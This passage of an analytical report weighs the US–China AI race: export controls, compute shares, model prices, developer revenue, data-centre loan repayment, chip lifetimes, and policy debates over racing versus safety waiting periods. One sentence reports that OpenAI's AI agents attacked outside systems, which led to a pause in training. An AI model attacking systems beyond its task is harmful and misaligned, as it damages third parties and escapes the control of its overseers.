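Critics of the controls argue that they push Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and to get more out of each chip, while American suppliers lose a large market. All three have happened to some degree. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and Tencent has added domestic chips. Lau predicts that every Chinese AI company will eventually depend on domestic chips. He also said that the efficiency of Tencent's computing had risen rapidly each year, according to TMTPost's *可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026).

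The restrictions have been expensive for Nvidia. China brought in $17 billion, about 13 percent of the company's revenue, in its financial year to January 2025. When the US government restricted the H20 that April, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, had warned in June 2023 that a ban would make American industry permanently lose the chance to compete in China. Nvidia has since stopped selling there, so her warning looks accurate so far.

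US controls were only part of the reason Chinese companies switched to Huawei chips. China's government was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. When the United States offered to sell better chips in 2026, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. Looser controls might have slowed the switch but probably would not have prevented it. Nvidia could also sell many of the chips elsewhere, because American companies were short of them.

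American developers can use any method that Chinese developers publish, and on far more chips. This weakens the argument that the controls backfire by pushing Chinese developers to become more efficient. The controls would backfire in this way only if Chinese developers kept a better method to themselves or found one that worked especially well on Chinese hardware.

Supporters of the controls made bad predictions too. In October 2022, some experts estimated that the first rule put American technology at least three years ahead (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). In Epoch AI's measurements, the best Chinese model was never half that far behind.

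RAND's view that the controls would do more to hold back China's AI industry as a whole than any single training run has held up well. Moonshot trained K3, but it used Nvidia chips overseas. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The controls have not yet made China self-sufficient. By Parekh's account, Nvidia's chips will provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's this year.

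### How much of the lead comes from restricting China

To estimate the effect of the controls, we have to guess how many chips China would have had without them. Until the United States tightened the controls in October 2023, China and a few smaller restricted markets provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If China had bought the same share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have bought 4 to 5 million.

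| China's access to chips | American advantage in compute | Lag at twelvefold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No controls, China has 20–25 percent of the world's chips | 3–4 to 1 | 5.3–6.7 months |
| Controls as they worked up to the end of 2025 | 6 to 1 | 8.7 months |
| American companies take over every chip China rents | 10 to 1 | 11.1 months |

On these figures, US restrictions on China accounted for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the lag that compute alone would have produced at the end of 2025, and American spending accounted for the rest. If China lost all its rented chips, the restrictions' share would rise to between two-fifths and half.

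The real share is probably at the lower end. Chinese cloud companies accounted for only about 16 percent of the two countries' combined cloud investment in 2025, so they would have had to spend much more to buy a fifth of the world's chips. They might have done so, since Tencent was investing less than planned because it couldn't get chips. Tencent has since gone from net cash of 58 billion yuan (about $8 billion) to net debt of 14 billion yuan in one quarter, as it spent heavily on computing. 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Tencent will keep investing until 2028.

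Restricting a rival costs much less per month of lead gained than building does. By the earlier estimate, an American developer with a five-gigawatt fleet would have to spend about $220 billion to add 3.3 months to its lead. Taking away China's rented chips would add two and a half months, and the main cost would be lost sales and rent. But some of that rent was repaying loans. Asian data-centre operators are already looking for American tenants to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November. It may be too soon for the rule to explain much of that fall, but a policy that protects the American lead can still hurt data-centre lenders.

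It is also easier to reverse than the construction of a data centre. If Nvidia resumed sales and Beijing let companies buy the million chips that the January 2026 policy could allow, those chips would almost exactly offset the loss of all the computing power China rents abroad.

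## Prices, usage and whether the borrowed money can be repaid

A longer American lead helps lenders only if customers pay more for American models, or if they rent plenty of computing power whichever models they use. In autumn 2026, both seemed to be happening. Revenue at the leading American developers was growing very fast despite competition from cheap Chinese models, and chip rents looked high enough to repay a data-centre loan. But the loans take years to repay, and chip rents have collapsed once before.

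### What the same work costs

Developers charge by the token, with separate prices for text a model reads and text it writes. Text the model has already processed in the same job, known as cached input, costs much less. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it compared the model's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token.

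| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Whether DeepSeek's or OpenAI's model is cheaper depends on the job. If both use the same number of tokens, summarising a 100,000-token document in 2,000 tokens costs 18 cents with DeepSeek's and 8 cents with OpenAI's. A long coding job that reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads 5 million cached ones and writes 50,000 costs 42 cents with DeepSeek's and 68 cents with OpenAI's. In CAISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower than OpenAI's to 41 percent higher.

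Among stronger models, Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios. That saving is useful but much smaller than the 10 to 20 times that Alvin Graylin mentioned. By December, some Chinese models cost more than American ones. In results that Huxiu reported, GLM-5.4 cost five times as much per task as GPT-6.2 Sol and scored lower.

Chinese list prices may also be too low to last. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, wrote that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses while receiving support from state investment funds and subsidised computing. But open weights limit how far prices could rise, because where the licence allows it, any cloud company can download a model and sell access for a little more than its own running costs.

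### When a better model is worth more

CAISI's cost comparison leaves out tasks that either model failed, but customers pay for failures too. If a customer checks each attempt and tries again until one works, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is:

cost per finished task = (price of one attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

By CAISI's ratings, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with DeepSeek's model and $5 with OpenAI's. If software can check the answer for free, a finished task costs an average of $2 with DeepSeek's model and $5.38 with OpenAI's. If each check takes $20 of an employee's time, a finished task costs $42 with DeepSeek's model and about $27 with OpenAI's. At these prices, OpenAI's model is cheaper per finished task whenever a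 check costs more than about $3.65.

A lead of a few months should therefore be worth most in work that is difficult and slow to check, such as large changes to software or legal and financial analysis. It should be worth very little in sorting support messages or summarising calls, which older models already do well. Once a Chinese model can do a job nearly every time, customers have no reason to pay extra for an American one, and the American developer needs to sell its model for harder work.

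### How many customers use Chinese models

Nobody has a reliable count of AI use by the model's country of origin, and two estimates from December 2025 differ widely. A study by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model of their choice, found that Chinese open-weight models had handled about 13 percent of OpenRouter's tokens on average over the previous year. Their share reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks, up from about 1 percent in late 2024. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed American companies and estimated that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 1 percent of their language model API use.

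OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, many of them individuals or start-ups on tight budgets. Its data exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Menlo's survey has the opposite bias, and some managers who answered it may not know which model runs inside the software they buy. Neither source covers most consumer chatbot use, and both predate Kimi K3.

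Chinese models' share of tokens also overstates the revenue American developers lose. If Chinese models handled 30 percent of tokens at a fifth of the American price, they would earn only about 8 percent of the revenue. Customers also use cheaper models for some work they would not have bought at the higher price.

House committees concluded in their 20 November report that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. They attributed it to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier, and found no American open-weight model that competes at the same price and quality. The report looks more closely at three American companies, but lawmakers chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how common such use is.

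Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, where an assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

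Losing Airbnb's work costs American AI developers little. If each Airbnb interaction involved reading 4,000 tokens and writing 1,000, Airbnb would pay $600 a day at GPT-5.4 mini's prices, or about $220,000 a year. Ten times as many tokens would bring in $2.2 million a year, still a negligible share of OpenAI's revenue. Losing Cursor's work is more serious because Cursor sells coding help, a market that includes some of American AI developers' best-paying customers.

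Chinese developers gain even less. Bot Mutiny adds that Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. Alibaba can afford to give Qwen away, but a start-up like Moonshot needs income to train its next model. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Chinese developers start charging such customers, the pressure on American prices will ease a little.

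### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic and OpenAI both grew by about half in the third quarter of 2026, even though Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. The figures below come from Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

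| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 12 times | almost 3 times |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | –109% |

Anthropic's revenue includes all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI's includes only its share of some partner sales. The adjusted margins also leave out pay in shares, which cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Without such adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which its prospectus attributes mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

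Investors often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier. That discrepancy is a good reason to rely on quarterly accounts where they exist.

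Anthropic's results are the best available evidence that customers will pay for a lead. Rijo reports that the company had about 250 customers that had each spent at least $10 million over the previous year. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, so customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much. These companies could have switched to a cheaper model, and many of them must have engineers who could run an open-weight one, as Airbnb's do.

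Price competition was mild. Price reductions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is 3.4 percent of what its revenue would otherwise have been. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in the same period, so much of the pressure may have come from another American company. Anthropic's growth also slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter, but few companies of its size could have kept up that pace.

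This doesn't show how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on being months ahead of China. Customers also pay for reliability, security and tools that fit their existing software, and some would avoid a Chinese model whatever its price. That dependence will be tested if a Chinese model matches Anthropic's models on long tasks for a year or more. In 2026, no Chinese model stayed that close for more than a few months.

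Anthropic has little room for a price war. The research firm Sacra calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Prices 15 percent lower, with the same usage, would have eliminated its adjusted profit. OpenAI was already spending more than $2 for every dollar it took in.

### Whether the orders are firm

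Data-centre owners care less about a developer's profit than about whether it can pay its rent. Cloud revenue suggests demand for computing is strong. Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, took in $46 billion, and Microsoft's Azure had annualised revenue of $133 billion. ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026) reports that AWS's growth rate rose to 39 percent from about 37 percent the quarter before.

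Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, but some of the growth came from selling systems built around Google's own AI chips (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*, 2026). Those sales bring in money only once, unlike renting out computing capacity, which brings in continuing revenue.

Order backlogs, the value of signed contracts that a company has yet to fulfil, are even larger. At the end of 2025, AWS reported $244 billion and Google Cloud $240 billion. Oracle had reported $523 billion a month earlier. Including Microsoft's $625 billion, the total is $1.6 trillion. As with Microsoft, a large part of these backlogs comes from very few customers, so their safety depends on the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic.

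By November 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half of that, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. To maintain its third-quarter ratio of revenue to compute spending, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, a little over twice its October run rate. At October's rate of growth, revenue would reach that level in about six months, but growth that fast can't last long.

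Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, Nolan reports, and it raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these sums would cover about two years of the average commitments even if customers paid nothing. If demand fell, shareholders would therefore absorb losses before the lenders who financed its data centres.

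OpenAI's position is weaker. Its reported agreement with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, which is more than its annualized revenue in September. It can pay only if revenue grows very fast or investors keep funding it.

Some of these contracts are also easier to leave than their size suggests. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, worth up to $45 billion, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. At any time, a lender to SpaceX can therefore count on only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion. Long leases and take-or-pay contracts protect lenders much better.

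### The payback sum

The capital recovery factor used earlier, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), also gives the cash a data centre needs each year to repay each dollar borrowed, with interest. Here, r is the loan's interest rate and n is the number of years in which the equipment earns enough to repay the loan. The formula assumes equal payments at the end of each year. The data centre must have this cash left after paying for electricity, staff, repairs and other running costs, so its revenue has to be higher.

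If earnings fall over time, the owner needs more at the start. When they fall by 30 percent a year, each year's earnings are 0.7 times the previous year's. The first year's cash, X, must satisfy:

loan = X / (1 + r) + 0.7X / (1 + r)^2 + 0.7²X / (1 + r)^3 + ...

Interest rates vary with the borrower. The bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus paid 6.58 percent, and CoreWeave sold bonds at 9 percent or slightly more in 2025. Private-credit funds typically charge 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than banks for construction loans, according to the law firm White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. The table covers roughly this range for a $10 billion loan.

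| Interest rate | Yearly cash, 3 years | Yearly cash, 5 years | Yearly cash, 6 years | First-year cash if earnings fall 30% a year for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $3.74 billion | $2.37 billion | $2.03 billion | $4.12 billion |
| 8% | $3.88 billion | $2.50 billion | $2.16 billion | $4.29 billion |
| 10% | $4.02 billion | $2.64 billion | $2.30 billion | $4.47 billion |

The working life of the equipment affects the yearly payment much more than the interest rate does. Raising the rate from 6 to 10 percent adds 11 percent to the yearly payment over five years. Shortening the life from six years to three at 6 percent adds 84 percent, so a borrower that overestimates how long its chips will earn money can lose more than it saves through cheap credit.

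Current rents can be used to test whether a project could repay its debt. Nvidia rates its eight-chip B200 server at up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt of server power would run about 560,000 chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, each chip and its share of the building cost about $79,000. The test assumes that the owner borrows the full amount at 8 percent, rents out each chip for 7,000 hours a year (80 percent of the time) and pays $1 an hour in running costs.

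| How long the project earns money | Rent needed per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| 6 years, steady earnings | $3.44 |
| 5 years, steady earnings | $3.83 |
| 3 years, steady earnings | $5.38 |
| 5 years, earnings falling 30% a year | $5.84 in the first year |

In late November the rent for a B200 was $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price the project could repay its debt in every row of the table. If the rent halved to $4.76, the project could still repay its debt over five or six years of steady earnings, but not over three years or if earnings fell by 30 percent a year.

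However, $9.52 is probably more than most owners get. The figure is implied by one market index, and large customers usually sign contracts for several years at a discount. According to Anthropic's prospectus, short-term computing costs "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. An owner that took a long contract at $5 an hour would have a safer income but a much smaller margin to absorb unexpected costs.

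In other ways the calculation is too pessimistic. Owners rarely borrow the whole cost, and the building and power equipment will outlast the first set of chips. Customers may also rent the chips for more or less than the assumed 80 percent of the time. The bond investor PIMCO warns that many optimistic forecasts depend on rates of use not yet seen on a large scale. If customers rented these chips only half the time, the rent needed over five steady years would rise to about $5.50, even if hourly running costs stayed the same.

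### How long a chip earns money

Companies assume different useful lives for their servers when they calculate depreciation, the part of a server's cost deducted from profits each year. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave have assumed six years. In January 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. That same month Amazon, which was buying much of the same hardware, shortened its estimate for some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was advancing faster.

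The investor Michael Burry, who was betting against some AI companies at the time, argued in November 2025 that the chips' true useful life was two or three years, and that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If he was right, the companies' reported profits would be too high, but the cash they had already spent would be the same. Lenders, however, worry that the chips will stop earning rent before the loan ends.

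Chips can physically last more than three years. Meta's report on training Llama 3 listed 220 failures of chips or their memory among 16,384 H100s in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year. At that rate, more than half would still be running after six years without repairs. CoreWeave said in late 2025 that when a contract for some of its H100s ended, it rented them out again for 95 percent of the original price. Google's head of AI infrastructure said the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully used. Both companies had an interest in making old chips look valuable, but market rents are consistent with their claims.

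The H100 came out in 2022. The technology writer Eugene Cheah estimated that its hourly rent fell from as much as $8 in 2023 to about $2 in October 2024. Two years later it had recovered to $2.74 in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rent was still rising in late November. Burry's estimate of two to three years therefore looks too short for the H100, at least while computing is scarce.

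Since 2023, the H100's rent has fallen by an average of about 30 percent a year, the rate in the harshest row of the table. Nearly all of the drop came in about the first 18 months, the worst time for an owner repaying a loan. But few customers ever paid $8, so an owner with long contracts would have suffered less.

A shortage of electricity may lead owners to replace chips that still work. An H100 server needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so a chip rented at $2.74 an hour earns about $2.10 per kilowatt-hour. A B200 at $9.52 earns about $5.30. The two rents come from different measures, but the gap is wide. An owner that can't get more power therefore has a strong reason to swap old chips for new ones, while one with spare power would keep both. White & Case points to a related risk for lenders, that tenants will move to newer and cheaper buildings when their leases end instead of renewing.

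Five years seems a reasonable estimate of the useful life of chips bought in 2026, though a cautious lender would want its money back in four. The H100 has stayed useful for so long largely because newer chips have been scarce. If the building boom ends that shortage, it will also shorten the useful life of equipment borrowers have already bought.

### Cheap models and the demand for computing

Chinese competition could hurt developers by lowering the price of models, and data-centre owners by lowering demand for compute. Either can happen without the other. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, OpenAI and Anthropic earn nothing from that use, but the owner of the servers is still paid.

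The reason a model is cheap also affects demand for computing power. If a Chinese developer sells at a loss, each task still needs the same computing power, so any extra use adds to demand. If its model needs less computing power per task, demand could fall unless people use it much more. Some cheap Chinese models need a lot of computing power. Kimi K3 is far larger than other open-weight models, and K3.1 Pro writes unusually long answers.

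For small changes, the price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose a new method cuts both the price of a task and the computing it needs to a tenth. Total computing would then grow only if the elasticity were above 1. With an elasticity of 1.2, use would rise almost 16-fold and total computing would rise by 58 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, use would roughly triple and total computing would fall by 68 percent.

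OpenRouter's study found that a model with a 10 percent lower price had only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, a price elasticity of less than 0.1. But the study compared different models at the same time, and expensive models are usually better, which hides some of the effect of price. It also can't show how many new uses would appear if all models became cheaper.

Across the market as a whole, cheaper models do not seem to have reduced the demand for compute. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors worried that DeepSeek's cheap models would reduce the demand for chips. The largest cloud companies then spent more than ever. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on cloud infrastructure was 55 percent higher than a year earlier, ServerNews reports, and the rent for a four-year-old H100 had gone up even though much better chips were available. If demand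 had fallen, the oldest chips should have lost value first.

These figures make it unlikely that cheap models have reduced demand so far, but they can't prove that low prices raised it. Models became much more capable over the same period, so customers found more work for them. Developers' spending on research and training also added to demand, and some of that money came from investors and suppliers.

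Data-centre owners are therefore at greater risk from developers' financial troubles than from cheap models themselves. OpenAI alone uses an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute. If a price war left it unable to pay, many of the chips it uses would come onto the rental market at about the same time. In the example above, the owner of a B200 whose earnings were falling by 30 percent a year could repay the loan only if the first year's rent stayed above $5.84. A 39 percent drop from November's price would take the rent below that.

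## Policy documents: whether the two countries are in the same race

A government could protect lenders from a fall in chip rents by guaranteeing their loans. It would have more reason to do so if it believed data centres would decide a race with China. American officials and executives often talk about such a race. Chinese leaders do too, but their main plans focus more on getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices than on building the most capable system first.

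### What the United States is trying to win

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan made global dominance in AI the goal and predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. Its measures included faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and support for open-weight models. It also treated slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck, so even in Washington, winning involves more than having the best model.

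Trump has since put more emphasis on capability. In September 2026 he signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Days later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But his administration has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

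### What China is trying to win

China's State Council, its cabinet, launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025. Its main targets are for use, with AI devices and agents meant to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users in key areas by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritizes "embodied AI" (AI in robots and other machines) and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls. Chan (2026) reports that embodied AI is also a key target for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

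Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that makes many industries more productive, and that they are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all intellectual work. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI. DeepSeek's founder has called it his company's destination. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and promised to spend more on AI than Alibaba had planned.

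Some evidence also counts against Chan's view of the government. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, often translated as AGI. But Luong explains that in Chinese documents the phrase usually means AI with broad abilities, which need not match a human mind. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. That sounds like a race, though it doesn't specify an end goal. Outsiders also can't see Beijing's internal debates, as Abiri notes, so its published plans may not reveal all its aims.

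Chinese officials have also begun to discuss the dangers of very capable AI. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. That month China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's entire life cycle. These statements show that Beijing takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but not that it wants to be the first to achieve one.

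Chan seems right about the government's priorities, but they may partly reflect China's constraints. He attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption partly to shortages of chips and capital, and Luong leaves open whether China's strategy is a preference or a necessity. Moonshot trained the very large Kimi K3 when it could rent enough chips abroad, which suggests that Chinese developers pursue more capable models when they have the resources. The leading companies in both countries therefore seem to be in much the same race, even if their governments are not.

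### How open models and factories could help each other

Luong's *Two Loops*, written for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes two feedback loops that could give China an advantage even if it doesn't have the best model. In the digital loop, developers publish cheap open-weight models, other people adopt and modify them, and the improvements attract more users. In the physical loop, companies put AI into factories, warehouses and robots, which produce data that isn't available on the internet. Developers then use that data to make better models for the same work.

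The digital and physical loops reinforce each other because a free model makes it cheaper to automate a factory, and a better industrial model gives more factories a reason to adopt it. Beijing encourages this by letting companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. Export controls mainly affect the digital loop. A model that inspects car parts needs far less computing power than a frontier model, so a chip shortage would slow the physical loop less.

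The argument is plausible, but its weak point is the assumption that data from users will get back to developers. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba doesn't automatically learn from the conversations. A factory owner may refuse to share production data that could help a competitor, and data from one production line may be of little use on another. China can deploy more machines, and the robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But Chan considers American companies the leaders in self-driving cars and in models for controlling robots, so wide deployment has not yet given China the best models in those fields.

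For American borrowers, success in the physical loop could mean lost sales abroad even if their own models stayed ahead.

### How talk of a race affects spending

American developers often mention China when they ask their government for help. When the administration invited comments on its Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and argued that state AI laws could weaken American leadership. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic wanted fewer barriers to building power supplies and warned that developers might otherwise have to move abroad. Abiri quotes all three submissions as examples of companies appealing to national security to seek favourable policies.

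Such comparisons often focus on electricity. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. OpenAI proposed that the United States build 100 gigawatts a year. The figures are fair evidence of how fast China builds, but China's new capacity serves its whole economy, and its AI developers lack chips more than power.

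Each country's actions also give the other a reason to spend. Chan describes how American controls in 2022 and 2023 pushed Beijing to build up its whole chip supply chain. In January 2025, days after announcing Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project, Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited the rapid progress of Chinese rivals when it urged tighter export controls in July 2026. In *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, Croucher (2026) even uses the scandal over Jensen Huang's private life to argue that America should move faster.

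It is hard to tell how much of the investment would have happened without competition from China. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. The prospect of a market that large is a commercial reason to build regardless of China. American companies also compete mainly with one another for customers. Talk of a race probably matters more for permits, power lines and regulation, where companies need the government's agreement, than for the decision to invest.

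### What the government has agreed to pay for

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it easier and cheaper to borrow for chips. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed them for American chip factories. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that if one American frontier developer failed, others would take its place. By that argument, the country could keep its lead even if a developer went bankrupt.

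OpenAI had also asked the White House that October to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to data centres, AI servers and grid equipment. It suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid components. This aid would help data centres without guaranteeing their debts.

The government has been more willing to finance electricity. In autumn 2025 the Energy Department guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing for American Electric Power's transmission lines and lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. In July, Congress also passed a tax law that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. A company that buys $60 billion of servers can cut its federal tax bill by up to $12.6 billion that year, instead of spreading the saving over several years. The deduction helps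 Alphabet much more than OpenAI, which has no profits to tax.

A government guarantee on data-centre debt would matter mainly because it would shift losses from lenders to taxpayers. If it cut the interest rate on a five-year, $10 billion loan from 9 to 5 percent, the yearly payment would fall from $2.57 billion to $2.31 billion, or about 10 percent, by the payback formula used earlier. If the borrower defaulted, taxpayers would owe the lenders whatever remained unpaid, even if the United States had kept its lead. Lenders would also have less reason to check whether anyone needed the data centre.

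Chinese support also carries risks for taxpayers, but some of that support is modest. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. As calculated earlier, that would save only about 4 percent of a data centre's costs.

### Should safety wait until the race is won?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. A prominent example was the argument that the United States would lose to China without a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but Congress never enacted it.

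Abiri argues that this trade makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows development substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. AI capabilities spread within months. Clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness. Weaker oversight makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI more likely, whichever country is ahead.

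The first point is the best supported, since the lead in summer 2026 was probably less than eight months. The evidence from environmental rules is weaker, because a few months' delay matters much less to a carmaker than to an AI developer whose rival is five months behind.

Supporters of speed reply that a short lead can still be worth protecting. It could decide the outcome if AI takes over most AI research. A government with better AI might also have a few months to fix weaknesses in its computer systems before a rival could exploit them. Fast diffusion supports both sides of the argument, because it makes a lead hard to keep and means that even a brief slowdown could lose it.

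Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a small Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. Military strength also depends on manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. Parrack questions whether caution slows development much. After its AI agents attacked outside systems, OpenAI had to pause training and cancel a release, which delayed it by weeks or months. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks.

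### How much of the lead a waiting period would use

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress at the frontier and argued that companies could coordinate a slowdown without giving up the American lead (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His November essay proposes a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that period, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

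Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A 60-day wait sets progress back by less than 60 days, because researchers can keep working with older models. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so even 60 days without any AI help would set researchers back only about 30 days.

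Waits after several models can add up, however, because each delayed model starts helping with the next one later. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the total effect using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI accelerates its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table compares these delays with the lead of five to eight months estimated for summer 2026, assuming that China doesn't slow down.

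| What happens | American delay | Share of a five-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research stops once for 60 days | 60 days | 39% | 25% |
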